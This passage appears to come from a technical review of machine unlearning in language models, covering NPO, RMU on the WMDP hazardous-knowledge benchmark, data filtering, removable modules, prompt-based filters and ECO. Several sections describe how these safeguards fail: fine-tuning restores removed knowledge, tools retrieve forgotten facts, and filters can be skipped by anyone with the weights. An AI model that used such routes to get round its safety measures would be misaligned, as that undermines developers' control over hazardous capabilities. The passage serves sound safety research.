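Both new methods removed the answers and preserved far more than NPO did, yet on TOFU's test token-wise NPO did no better than the model before unlearning. The test measures how closely a model resembles a retrained one, whereas Wang, Zhou and colleagues aim to remove as much as possible, and here removing the answers did not produce that resemblance. NPO also failed the test, although it had passed on the same set in its original paper and in the tests of RKLD and ULD. This run used different settings and five passes over the data instead of ten, which suggests that NPO's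 success depends a good deal on tuning.

### Is the original model needed for comparison?

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that some of NPO's problems come from comparing every answer with the original model. Because W starts at 1 for every answer, the first steps are almost pure gradient ascent and can do lasting damage. NPO also pushes each answer's probability away from its original value, even if that value was already low. In their tests, NPO worked better on the longer half of TOFU's answers (forget quality 0.81) than on the shorter half (0.58).

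Their version, SimNPO, removes the original model from the loss and adjusts for the answer's length, |y|. With its optional margin set to zero, as in most of their experiments, the weight on gradient ascent becomes

$$W'=\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}$$

where p̄ is the average probability per token (a geometric mean). With β = 1 and p̄ = 0.9, a 10-token answer gets a weight of 0.095 and a 40-token answer 0.024. If p̄ for the short answer falls to 0.1, its weight falls to 0.018.

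On TOFU's 5% set, SimNPO raised forget quality from NPO's 0.79 to 0.99, but utility only from 0.57 to 0.58. Utility improved more on the Harry Potter books in MUSE, where SimNPO scored 48.3, compared with 23.7 for NPO and 74.5 for a retrained model. But SimNPO scored zero for knowledge of the books, while the retrained model scored 28.9, so SimNPO still forgot too much. Three of NPO's four creators worked on SimNPO, so they were criticising their own earlier method. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that SimNPO often strays far from the original model and loses much of its utility, even with training on a retain set.

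### Damage close to the forgotten material

NPO didn't fix the knowledge entanglement that Maini and colleagues had found with gradient difference. In Fan and colleagues' results for NPO, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones hardly changed for real authors (0.93 to 0.91) or world facts (0.91 to 0.90), but it fell from 0.98 to 0.47 for the retained invented authors, even though NPO kept training the model on them. With SimNPO, it fell to 0.54.

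Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, found a related weakness in models made to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They put a hazardous question in front of a harmless exam question with four options, and scored only the harmless one. RMU, which pushes a model's internal activations towards a random direction, had barely lowered the accuracy of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on ordinary exam questions (58.1% to 56.5%). With the hazardous question in front, accuracy fell from 55.9% to 29.5%, not much better than guessing. The RMU model also correctly answered that chlorophyll makes plants green, but wrote gibberish when the same question followed a preface about biosecurity.

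One explanation is that many methods push the internal representation of unwanted material away from its old position without specifying where it should end up. A harmless question that mentions the same subject can then produce a representation that later layers can't use. RA² instead pulls the representation towards the nearest of 5,000 examples taken from ordinary text. It forgot roughly as much as RMU and scored 42.2% on harmless questions that followed hazardous ones, which is better than RMU but still a large loss. In a separate run, pushing the representation away from the nearest example worked equally well for forgetting but lowered that score from 43.0% to 24.0%.

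Ling and colleagues argue that NPO has the same flaw, since it also specifies only what to move away from. Their main comparison doesn't include NPO, so the size of the problem there is unclear. In their test on MUSE's Harry Potter books, NPO with a KL penalty scored 44.6 for retained knowledge and RA² scored 55.4, while their scores for remaining knowledge of the books were similar.

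## How does WMDP measure hazardous knowledge, and can it be removed?

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge together with RMU, the method that made Zephyr do worse on harmless questions placed after hazardous ones. Li, Pan and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer could make a model forget the knowledge behind biological or computer attacks and still keep ordinary biology and computer science. They aimed to remove a capability and had no retrained model for comparison, so they relied mainly on exam questions.

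### Questions close to the danger

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,987 are on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

A public list of the most dangerous questions and their answers would help attackers, so the experts worked out the stages of an attack and asked about knowledge close to the dangerous part, such as a prerequisite topic or a single component. Malicious software, for example, needs a way in, a trigger and a payload, so a model that knows little about these parts probably can't explain the whole. Most of the questions are about attack rather than defence, because a model should keep defensive knowledge such as laboratory safety rules.

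The WMDP team immediately removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts screened every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the benchmark against US export controls.

Two versions of WMDP are in circulation. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* announced the first, with 4,157 questions and an unlearning method called CUT. Li and colleagues published the second at the ICML conference in July 2024, with 3,668 questions and RMU in place of CUT. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

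In WMDP, unlike in TOFU, methods can't train on the test questions. The forget set for biology consists of research papers, and the one for cybersecurity consists of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. A language model rated the GitHub passages from 0 to 10 for detail about offensive techniques, and only those rated 9 or higher were included. A method therefore has to generalize from these texts to questions it hasn't seen. In biology this is easier than it sounds, because the forget set includes the papers the experts used to write the questions.

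### How RMU works

CUT steered the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, towards those of a novice. Li and colleagues tested which part of this mattered and found that the gain came from making the activations larger, whatever the direction. This led to a simpler method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning).

1. **Choose a layer and a target.** The developer picks a fairly early layer, ℓ, and draws a random vector u of length 1. The target is c·u, where c sets how large the activations should become. It stays the same throughout training.
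2. **Disrupt the hazardous text.** The model reads a passage from the forget set. For each token, the program measures the squared distance between the layer's activations and the target.
3. **Protect ordinary text.** The model reads a passage from Wikipedia, and the program measures how far the activations have moved from those of the original model, of which it keeps a frozen copy.
4. **Update three layers.** The program adds up the two losses and changes only the feed-forward weights in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ. It alternates between biology and cybersecurity.

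$$\mathcal{L}_{forget}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|h_\theta(t)-c\,u\big\|^2\Big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{retain}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\big\|^2\Big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{forget}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{retain}$$

Here h_θ(t) is the vector of activations at layer ℓ for token t, h₀(t) is the original model's, and |x| is the number of tokens in the passage. For Zephyr, ℓ was 7, so training changed layers 5, 6 and 7. The other settings were c = 6.5 and α = 1,200, and each run in the search for good settings took at most 500 updates.

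Suppose activations have only two numbers and u is (0.6, 0.8), which makes the target (3.9, 5.2). A hazardous token with activations (1, 0) adds 2.9² + 5.2², or about 35, to the loss. If the activations for an ordinary token drift from (0.5, 1.0) to (0.6, 1.0), the squared distance is only 0.01, but multiplying it by α gives 12. This small change to an ordinary token therefore adds about a third as much to the loss as leaving the hazardous token's activations unchanged.

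Li and colleagues think RMU works because later layers can't process such large activations. It may also work because the target is the same for every token. In the extreme case, layer 7 would produce the same activations for all hazardous words, so later layers couldn't use them to identify the topic. The formula doesn't specify a replacement answer. When the researchers pressed an unlearned model about a hazardous topic, it wrote "more" over and over.

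### What RMU removed

The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing gives 25%. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench is a test of conversation that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| with the three-term method | 59.5 | 39.5 | 41.4 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
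| with SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 40.4 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| with SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| with RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 58.6 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| with RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 55.4 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 55.2 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| with RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 54.7 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

RMU brought all three models close to the accuracy of random guessing on biology and cybersecurity questions, and lowered their MMLU scores by two points or less. None of the rival methods came close to this result, and two of them left Zephyr barely able to hold a conversation.

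The other methods had some disadvantages in this comparison, though. SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to diverge from the original on the forget set and match it elsewhere, while SSD shrinks the weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. The three-term method was designed for harmful answers to questions, but here it was applied to passages cut to 200 characters. But RMU has also done well against newer methods. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared nine unlearning methods on three recent open models. RMU lowered Qwen3.5's biology score from 83.2% to 44.1%, while negative preference optimisation lowered it only to 76.4%. RMU was among the better methods in every test, though not always the best.

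Li and colleagues measured chemistry knowledge but did not try to remove it, because they were unsure whether the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. Chemistry therefore works as a control. Zephyr's chemistry score was the same before and after RMU, so the method seems to have affected the fields it targeted rather than difficult science in general.

It was much less precise close to those fields. The MMLU average does not show its effect on two subjects a developer would want to keep.

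| Model | Virology | Computer security | College biology | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 50.0 → 49.0 |
| Yi-34B | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

After RMU, Zephyr and Yi did no better than guessing on introductory virology, which nurses and students need. The choice of retain set probably explains much of this. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers and programming texts as a retain set, but they found that RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, so they used Wikipedia articles instead. Nothing in those articles distinguishes a textbook chapter on viruses from a dangerous protocol.

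The researchers also looked for knowledge that the model might have kept but not shown. They trained linear probes on half the questions to pick the right option from the model's activations, then tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. However, a probe trained on about 640 biology questions can easily miss information, especially if the model stores it in a complicated form.

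The announcement of the first release claimed that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". In the later paper, Li and colleagues write more cautiously that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it changes only three layers. Fine-tuning on the cybersecurity texts did bring the score back. They designed the method for companies that keep their weights private and can apply it just before offering a model to the public. Vetted virologists and security researchers would still get the original model.

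### Ignorant, or just unable to answer?

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker needs, but that a high score doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous, because it may be unable to put the facts together. The first claim depends on how well the questions serve as a proxy for the hazardous knowledge that the benchmark deliberately leaves out.

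During screening, experts removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, which made them a good check on whether RMU worked beyond the public questions. Zephyr was about as accurate on these as on the public ones, both before and after RMU, so the forgetting extended to more dangerous facts than those in the public test. But a score on 122 questions has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and the private questions came from the same process as the public ones. They also don't measure how useful the model would be to someone planning an attack.

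Another problem is that models can get many of the multiple-choice questions right from the options alone. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option gives the right answer to 46% of the biology questions. Three language models that were shown only the options got between 50% and 55% right, and all three were right on the same 405 questions, nearly a third of the total. The researchers set these aside as "shortcut" questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

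Not all of them are shortcuts. If one option states a true fact and the other three are false, a model that knows some biology can pick the true one without seeing the question. The team's own results suggest this happens often. The table compares a model with an otherwise similar one that was never trained on text flagged as hazardous biology.

| Biology questions | Trained on everything | Trained on filtered text |
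|---|---|---|
| All | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| Shortcut questions only | 73.3% | 49.1% |
| Robust questions only | 43.2% | 34.7% |

Filtering lowered the model's score by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by less than 9 on the robust ones. The 24-point drop suggests that test-taking tricks were not enough to answer the shortcut questions, since removing knowledge should otherwise have made little difference to that score.

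The filtered model is also the closest thing WMDP has to a retrained model, which makes it a useful baseline for RMU. It scored about 40% on the full biology test, but no better than chance on a version where it couldn't compare the options. So a model that has read little or none of the hazardous material can reach 40% by eliminating unlikely answers. Zephyr scored only 31.2% after RMU, although it is stronger than the filtered model on MMLU. If RMU had only removed the hazardous knowledge, Zephyr should have scored at least as high as the filtered model. RMU seems to have also damaged its ability to deal with such questions at all. That may be acceptable to a developer who only wants to keep dangerous answers from the public.

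### Knowing and doing

Being able to answer questions about a weapon is far from being able to make one. Li and colleagues expected this objection and replied that the practical obstacles may shrink as laboratories become more automated, and that some knowledge helps people get around them. These are fair reasons to measure knowledge, but they don't justify treating the WMDP score as a measure of danger.

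Newer evaluations try to measure "uplift", the extra help a person gets from a model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reviews results from several developers and finds that models help so much with information that the tests have hit their ceiling, while their help with carrying out a whole project is low and uncertain. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), experts compared plans from people who had a model's help with plans from people who didn't. In chemistry, they detected no gain in scientific accuracy. But when people revised an existing plan, the gain in practical planning came close to the study's threshold for concern, and a test of facts would have missed it.

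Trials with people have their own weaknesses. For Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices worked on a written plan with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, another open model. The company concluded that neither model materially helped them. But the trial had few participants, one of them an outlier, and covered a single pathogen. Nobody did laboratory work, so the trial could not test hands-on skill or access to materials.

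Developers still report WMDP scores, usually alongside other tests. A draft risk framework from xAI (2025) listed WMDP with the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, and xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes both. WMDP has become less useful for measuring progress. Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, scored 83.2% on biology and 57.6% on cybersecurity in Jin and colleagues' tests. GPT-4, which Li and colleagues used as an upper bound in 2024, had scored 82.2% and 55.3%.

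### Leaving the text out of training

A developer can try to avoid teaching a model hazardous biology rather than making it forget the material later. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

The filter has up to two stages. The first flags any training document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from the hazardous papers in WMDP's forget set. The stricter version of the filter drops every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main training data. The milder version adds a second stage, in which a small classifier reads the flagged documents and keeps those it classifies as harmless. Even with both stages applied throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

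The strict filter barely affected other abilities. The average score on four general benchmarks fell from 56.1% to 55.5%, and some milder versions scored slightly higher than the unfiltered model. The filter also removed a lot of harmless text. In tests on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it caught were hazardous. That share would probably be much lower on the web at large, where hazardous papers are rarer.

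Filtering's main advantage is that it lasts. The filtered models still scored low after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues expect a determined attacker to find it harder to get good hazardous text to train on than to run 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

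Filtering has limits that unlearning doesn't share:

- The developer has to decide before training, and can't apply it to an existing model.
- A filtered model can still use hazardous information that somebody puts in front of it. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking mostly prevented this, but no combination of defences survived fine-tuning and a supplied text together.
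- It seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a rude or compliant style doesn't depend on any particular ones.

They also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping it would displace accurate knowledge. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the WMDP scores. They suspect that the fake papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better, which is another reason to be cautious about differences of a few points on this test.

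Filtering the training data is the better choice for an open model that hasn't been trained yet, because its effects are hard to undo by fine-tuning and it takes few resources. For a model that a company has already trained and keeps on its own servers, RMU takes far fewer resources than retraining from scratch.

### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

When a filter misses a document, the model learns from it like any other and the mistake goes unnoticed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) aims to contain such mistakes by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and treating three kinds of text differently.

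1. Text labelled as hazardous changes only the reserved weights.
2. Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest learns to manage without them.
3. Text with no clear label trains everything as usual.

In selective gradient masking, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero after training. Hazardous text that slipped into the third group does less harm than one might expect, because it mostly changes the reserved weights, which already handle that subject.

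Researchers tested gradient masking on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using biology as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. At the same performance on other subjects, gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than data filtering did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. It needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on biology until it matched a model that had never lost the subject. This took 13 million tokens after RMU, 85 million or 92 million after filtering, depending on how strict the filter was, and 92 million after gradient masking.

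A developer who keeps the removable part instead of deleting it can give different users different models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive subject, such as virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics. A hospital laboratory could have the virology module switched on while everyone else has it switched off. Filtering would require a separate training run for each combination of subjects. With four modules and five versions of the model, their method took a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models.

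To compare the two, they scored each model by the share of the normal training computation that would have given a model the same skill. In a test on children's stories, a model that had never seen one of the topics scored 0.65 on it, and their model with that module switched off scored 0.61. Neither score is near zero, presumably because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict these stories from other stories. The results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though even the largest of these is small by current standards.

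Both methods need the developer to plan ahead, as SISA and FlexOlmo do. Jin and colleagues designed REX to create the same separation in existing mixture-of-experts models. It adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from those the model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. During further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts, and the model processes ordinary text without them. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to remove any hazardous knowledge that remains.

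On Qwen3.5, this lowered the biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%, and MMLU from 82.4% to 77.2%. After ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, the biology score rose to 42.8%, while the model that had been through RMU alone was back at 78.3%. The gap is large, but it depends on how the researchers did the fine-tuning. They put the removed experts back first, let them absorb whatever the model learned about hazardous subjects, and took them out again afterwards. A company can do this before it releases a model, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the removed experts, so this comparison doesn't show how the score would change if they fine-tuned it.

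It is also unclear how much of the removal comes from cutting out the experts. In another model, Intern-S2, cutting them out lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU clean-up then lowered it to 29.6%. After the same fine-tuning, the score rose to 55.0%. Moving hazardous knowledge into a removable part works only partly when that knowledge is already spread through all of a model's weights.

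## Can unlearning be done without changing the weights?

Some methods leave the model's weights alone and change what goes into the model or what comes out. RMU and removable modules require control of the weights, which a company doesn't have if it rents a model through an API (an interface for sending prompts and receiving answers). Even the model's owner may find that updating the weights for every unlearning request takes too much computing power. *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) reports that gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B took 65 to 69 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the largest models are many times bigger.

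### A wrong label in the prompt

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Pawelczyk and colleagues use this ability to counteract an example that a model was fine-tuned on.

1. The prompt begins with the example to forget, paired with a wrong label.
2. A few other training examples follow, with their correct labels.
3. The new query comes last, and the model supplies its label.

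Suppose the model must forget a negative review that reads "A dull and lifeless film." The prompt might be:

```
A dull and lifeless film. Positive
The cast is charming. Positive
I walked out after an hour. Negative
A dull and lifeless film.
```

The last line is the query, here the forgotten review itself. The first line makes the model less confident that the review is negative, and the correctly labelled examples keep it from overcorrecting. In the experiments, two correctly labelled examples were too few, and four or six usually worked best.

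The goal is for the model to be as confident about the review as a model that never trained on it. To test this, Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on random subsets of the data, so that each example was in half of them. For each example, they estimated how confidence in the right label varies among models that trained on it and then unlearned it, and among models that never saw it. The test compares the two:

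$$\Lambda=\frac{p_{\text{unlearned}}(c)}{p_{\text{never trained}}(c)}$$

If a confidence score c is four times as common among unlearned models as among models that never saw the example, Λ is 4, and the model has probably seen the example. The researchers set the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 1% of the models that never saw it. If unlearning is perfect, the test also flags 1% of the unlearned models. These estimates are rough because there are only five models in each group.

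On the 1.1-billion-parameter Bloom model, the method beat gradient ascent on this test in 14 of 16 combinations of data set and number of deletions. Gradient ascent kept higher accuracy with few deletions, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 20 deletions, while the prompt method's stayed level. The prompt method did more damage on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages.

| Deletions | Flagged before | Flagged after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
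|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.41% | 1.83% | 72.0% | 68.7% |
| 10 | 2.47% | 1.40% | 72.2% | 60.3% |

A 12-point loss is a lot to accept for hiding ten of 25,000 examples, especially since the test flagged only about 2.5% of cases to begin with.

*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that the method mainly tests classification rather than knowledge, and that making a model give wrong answers isn't true forgetting. The operator also has to keep every record the model is meant to forget and send it with each query. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might reconstruct the prompt and read the record. Prompts also get longer with each deletion, and a single answer took 0.42 seconds with one deletion but 1.64 seconds with 20. The method makes most sense as a patch until the developer can update or retrain the model, a use that Pawelczyk and colleagues also describe.

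### Instructions and filters

An even simpler approach is to tell the model to forget. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested instructions and filters as baselines that more complicated methods should beat.

Instructing Llama-2-7B to answer prompts about Harry Potter "as if you never knew about it" halved its familiarity score on Eldan and Russinovich's 300 prompts. Fine-tuning for 20 steps had lowered the score further. Larger models followed the instruction better. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored lower than the 7B model did after those 20 steps, and GPT-4 scored lower than all the Llama models, including the fine-tuned ones, largely because it refused to answer.

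The instruction also interfered with unrelated tasks. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing among its four options. Full fine-tuning lowered it by only two points. The instruction did no noticeable harm on two of the other three benchmarks.

On TOFU, the instruction had no effect. Thaker and colleagues instead had a second model read each answer, and the system withheld any answer that this model judged to contain information about a forgotten author. The table shows the percentage of forgotten questions blocked, followed by the percentage of retained questions still answered correctly.

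| Filter | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.0 / 99.8 | 97.5 / 99.6 | 92.2 / 99.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.5 / 75.3 | 99.5 / 9.9 | 92.5 / 21.2 |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier | 97 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 97 / 93 |

With ten names to check, the Llama model blocked nearly everything when used without extra training. Training one extra layer on top of it fixed most of the problem. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it wrote the TOFU biographies. A hospital also couldn't send private records to GPT-4 for checking without creating a new privacy risk.

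These filters separate the two sets of authors better than TOFU's fine-tuning baselines did, but, like a simple search for names, they don't meet TOFU's real standard. They also need a record of what to block. *ICCU* (2026) tests filters on accumulating requests by putting all the forgotten authors' names in one shared prompt, which with real people would be a list of everyone who had asked to be forgotten.

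On WMDP, a filter that checked the questions first reduced accuracy on neighbouring subjects much less than RMU did. Zephyr scored 48.2% on virology with the filter, compared with 25.9% after RMU. But with the filter it still answered 47.5% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, compared with 31.2% after RMU, so the filter was missing many of them.

### Scrambling the question

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, wanted the system to respond like a retrained model rather than give a stock refusal. In their method, ECO, a small classifier estimates the probability that a prompt concerns the unlearning target. If that probability is above a threshold, the system distorts the prompt before the main model processes it.

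The distortion acts on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens when they enter the model. ECO changes only the first number in each list, either by adding random noise or by setting it to zero. For noise, the developer has to choose a strength, σ. ECO searches for the value that brings the model's scores closest to those expected of a retrained model:

$$d(\sigma)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|m_i(\sigma)-\hat v_i\big|,\qquad \sigma\leftarrow\sigma-\eta\,\frac{d(\sigma+\mu)-d(\sigma-\mu)}{2\mu}$$

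Here m_i is the model's score on measure i, v̂_i is the target score, μ is a small change in σ, and η sets the step size. Suppose the target is 25% accuracy on multiple-choice questions and σ is 1. The program tries σ = 0.9, which gives 40% accuracy, and σ = 1.1, which gives 36%, so the distances from the target are 0.15 and 0.11. The estimated slope is (0.11 − 0.15) / 0.2 = −0.2, and with η = 1 the new σ is 1.2. The method learns only one number, σ, and requires running the model but not calculating gradients through it.

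On TOFU, the version of ECO that sets numbers to zero had a forget quality close to 1 for both models and all three sizes of forget set. Utility didn't change, because the classifier never flagged a question it should have let through. But the classifier had trained on all the questions in the forget set, which makes these results less impressive. When Thaker, Hu and colleagues later put a forgotten and a retained author in the same prompt, ECO usually failed.

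For WMDP, Liu and colleagues chose σ using Zephyr and 100 synthetic questions, then used the same value for every other model. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Method | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.2 | 48.3 | 43.1 | 58.9 |
| | Instruction | 63.2 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| | RMU | 29.7 | 47.1 | 28.1 | 57.5 |
| | ECO | 24.7 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 58.9 |
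| DeepSeek-V2 (236B) | None | 76.5 | 57.4 | 48.9 | 74.7 |
| | Instruction | 54.4 | 44.9 | 46.3 | 71.2 |
| | ECO | 23.2 | 27.0 | 23.8 | 74.7 |

ECO's developers repeated the multiple-choice tests on 100 models with 0.5 to 236 billion parameters. Model size hardly matters, since the classifier picks out the questions to garble and the main model only has to fail to answer them. But ECO's biology scores, like RMU's, are well below the roughly 40% scored by O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model, so on this test ECO doesn't behave like a model that was never trained on the material.

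The results depend on how well the classifier identifies its target. Thaker and colleagues found that the first WMDP classifiers used the line naming the exam subject, not the question itself. Liu and colleagues then trained a new classifier without that line. In another test, a classifier trained on only two chemistry questions missed about 27% of the hazardous questions overall.

The copyright test of ECO used OLMo-7B fine-tuned on either the first Harry Potter book or BBC news articles. It compared how similar the model's output was to the original text with how similar it had been before fine-tuning, and averaged the gap over four similarity measures. ECO reduced this gap from 74.7 to 2.1 for the book and from 71.2 to 1.5 for the news. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty did slightly better on the book, with a gap of 1.0, but lowered general utility from 52.6 to 47.4, while ECO left it unchanged.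 The news classifier was trained only on headlines, which were also the test prompts, so a user who pasted in a paragraph from the body of an article might well get the next one.

### Is filtering a kind of unlearning?

Maini and colleagues, among others, argue that real unlearning requires changing the model, because a filter leaves the data's influence in the weights. Liu and colleagues cite the GDPR as a reason for unlearning, but they explicitly exclude privacy from the threats ECO is meant to address. They also acknowledge that anyone with the weights can skip the classifier.

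Thaker and colleagues accept that filters don't meet the formal definitions of unlearning, but question whether fine-tuning is any better in practice. They argue that fine-tuning has not been shown to protect the data more reliably, and that most benchmarks test only outputs. A developer who has published the weights cannot recall the old copies. If the weights are private, outsiders see only the model's answers, which a filter can control just as well. So either a filter is good enough for those outsiders, or researchers need tests that examine the weights.

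This is a strong argument about the tests. ECO achieves near-perfect forget quality on TOFU without changing any weights, so that score can't establish that a model has lost anything. The argument is weaker about erasure, because an employee or a thief may get hold of the weights, and the company may build its next product on them and forget to include the filter. Article 17 also requires erasure, which is more than keeping data out of a chatbot's answers. A filter leaves all of the data's influence in the weights, while it is uncertain how much remains after gradient ascent.

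The objection matters less for hazardous knowledge, where suppression may be enough, and a company can combine a filter with RMU.

### What retrieval, memory and tools change

Many assistants now look up documents, store earlier conversations and search the web, so a fact removed from the weights can still appear in their answers. Xu and colleagues call this "split forgetting". Restoring a backup can also cause it, for example by bringing back a deleted address.

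Current assistants are bad at deleting information from a memory store, although this should be easier than deleting it from weights because the records are separate. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems with three language models on 50 long simulated conversation histories, in which users make 135 requests to forget something, such as a home address or everything about their health. To pass, a system had to store the information, remove it when asked, resist simple attempts to extract it and keep unrelated memories. No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests, or about two of the 135, and most passed none. They either left the information extractable by simple attacks or deleted far more than the user had asked.

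A model with search tools can also look up the facts it was trained to forget. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used negative preference optimisation to make Qwen-3-4B forget facts about public figures. Its score on those facts fell from 57.7 to 44.6, then rose to 68.6 when it could use tools. They then added a training stage that rewarded the model for refusing and penalised it for searching for the forgotten facts or revealing them. This lowered the score with tools to 47.5, but the score on related facts also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8.

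Whether the first result is a failure depends on the purpose of unlearning. A model retrained without the data would find the same public facts if it had a search engine, so the result meets the usual standard for data removal. But if the aim is to keep people from getting instructions for a weapon, the result is a failure, because they can get them whether the model remembers the instructions or looks them up.

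Some developers want a model that forgets a fact but can still use it when the prompt supplies it. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) gives sample answers about Hina Ameen's upbringing in Karachi. A model unlearned with negative preference optimisation placed her in Tokyo, and one unlearned with RMU wrote "sb" over and over. Versions trained to keep using information in the prompt answered correctly.

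It can be hard to tell which part of an assistant an answer came from. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, added a memory store and a simulated web search to TOFU. After unlearning with a KL penalty, Qwen3-8B's word-overlap score on questions about forgotten authors was 16.8, rising to 30.1 with memory and 36.9 with memory and search. Scores for retained authors rose more, from 19.1 to 63.0. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore forgotten answers, but they state that the memory and search files contained no record of the forgotten authors. If so, the memory may only have helped the model write in TOFU's style, which would raise the overlap without revealing a fact.

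In such systems, a filter on the final answer can catch an address the model was meant to forget, whether it came from the weights, an old conversation or a web page. ECO's classifier would miss the address if the user's question looked harmless and the address came up later in a search result.

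## Is the knowledge still in the model after unlearning?

A filter leaves the forgotten material in the weights by design. Methods that change the weights aim to remove it, but a low test score can mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model still has it and no longer expresses it. The re-examinations of the Harry Potter model and the recovery of edited facts both suggest that the knowledge often remains.

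Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and a developer in that world trained a model and then made it forget the year. If the year is really gone, nobody could tell from the final weights which world the model came from:

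$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

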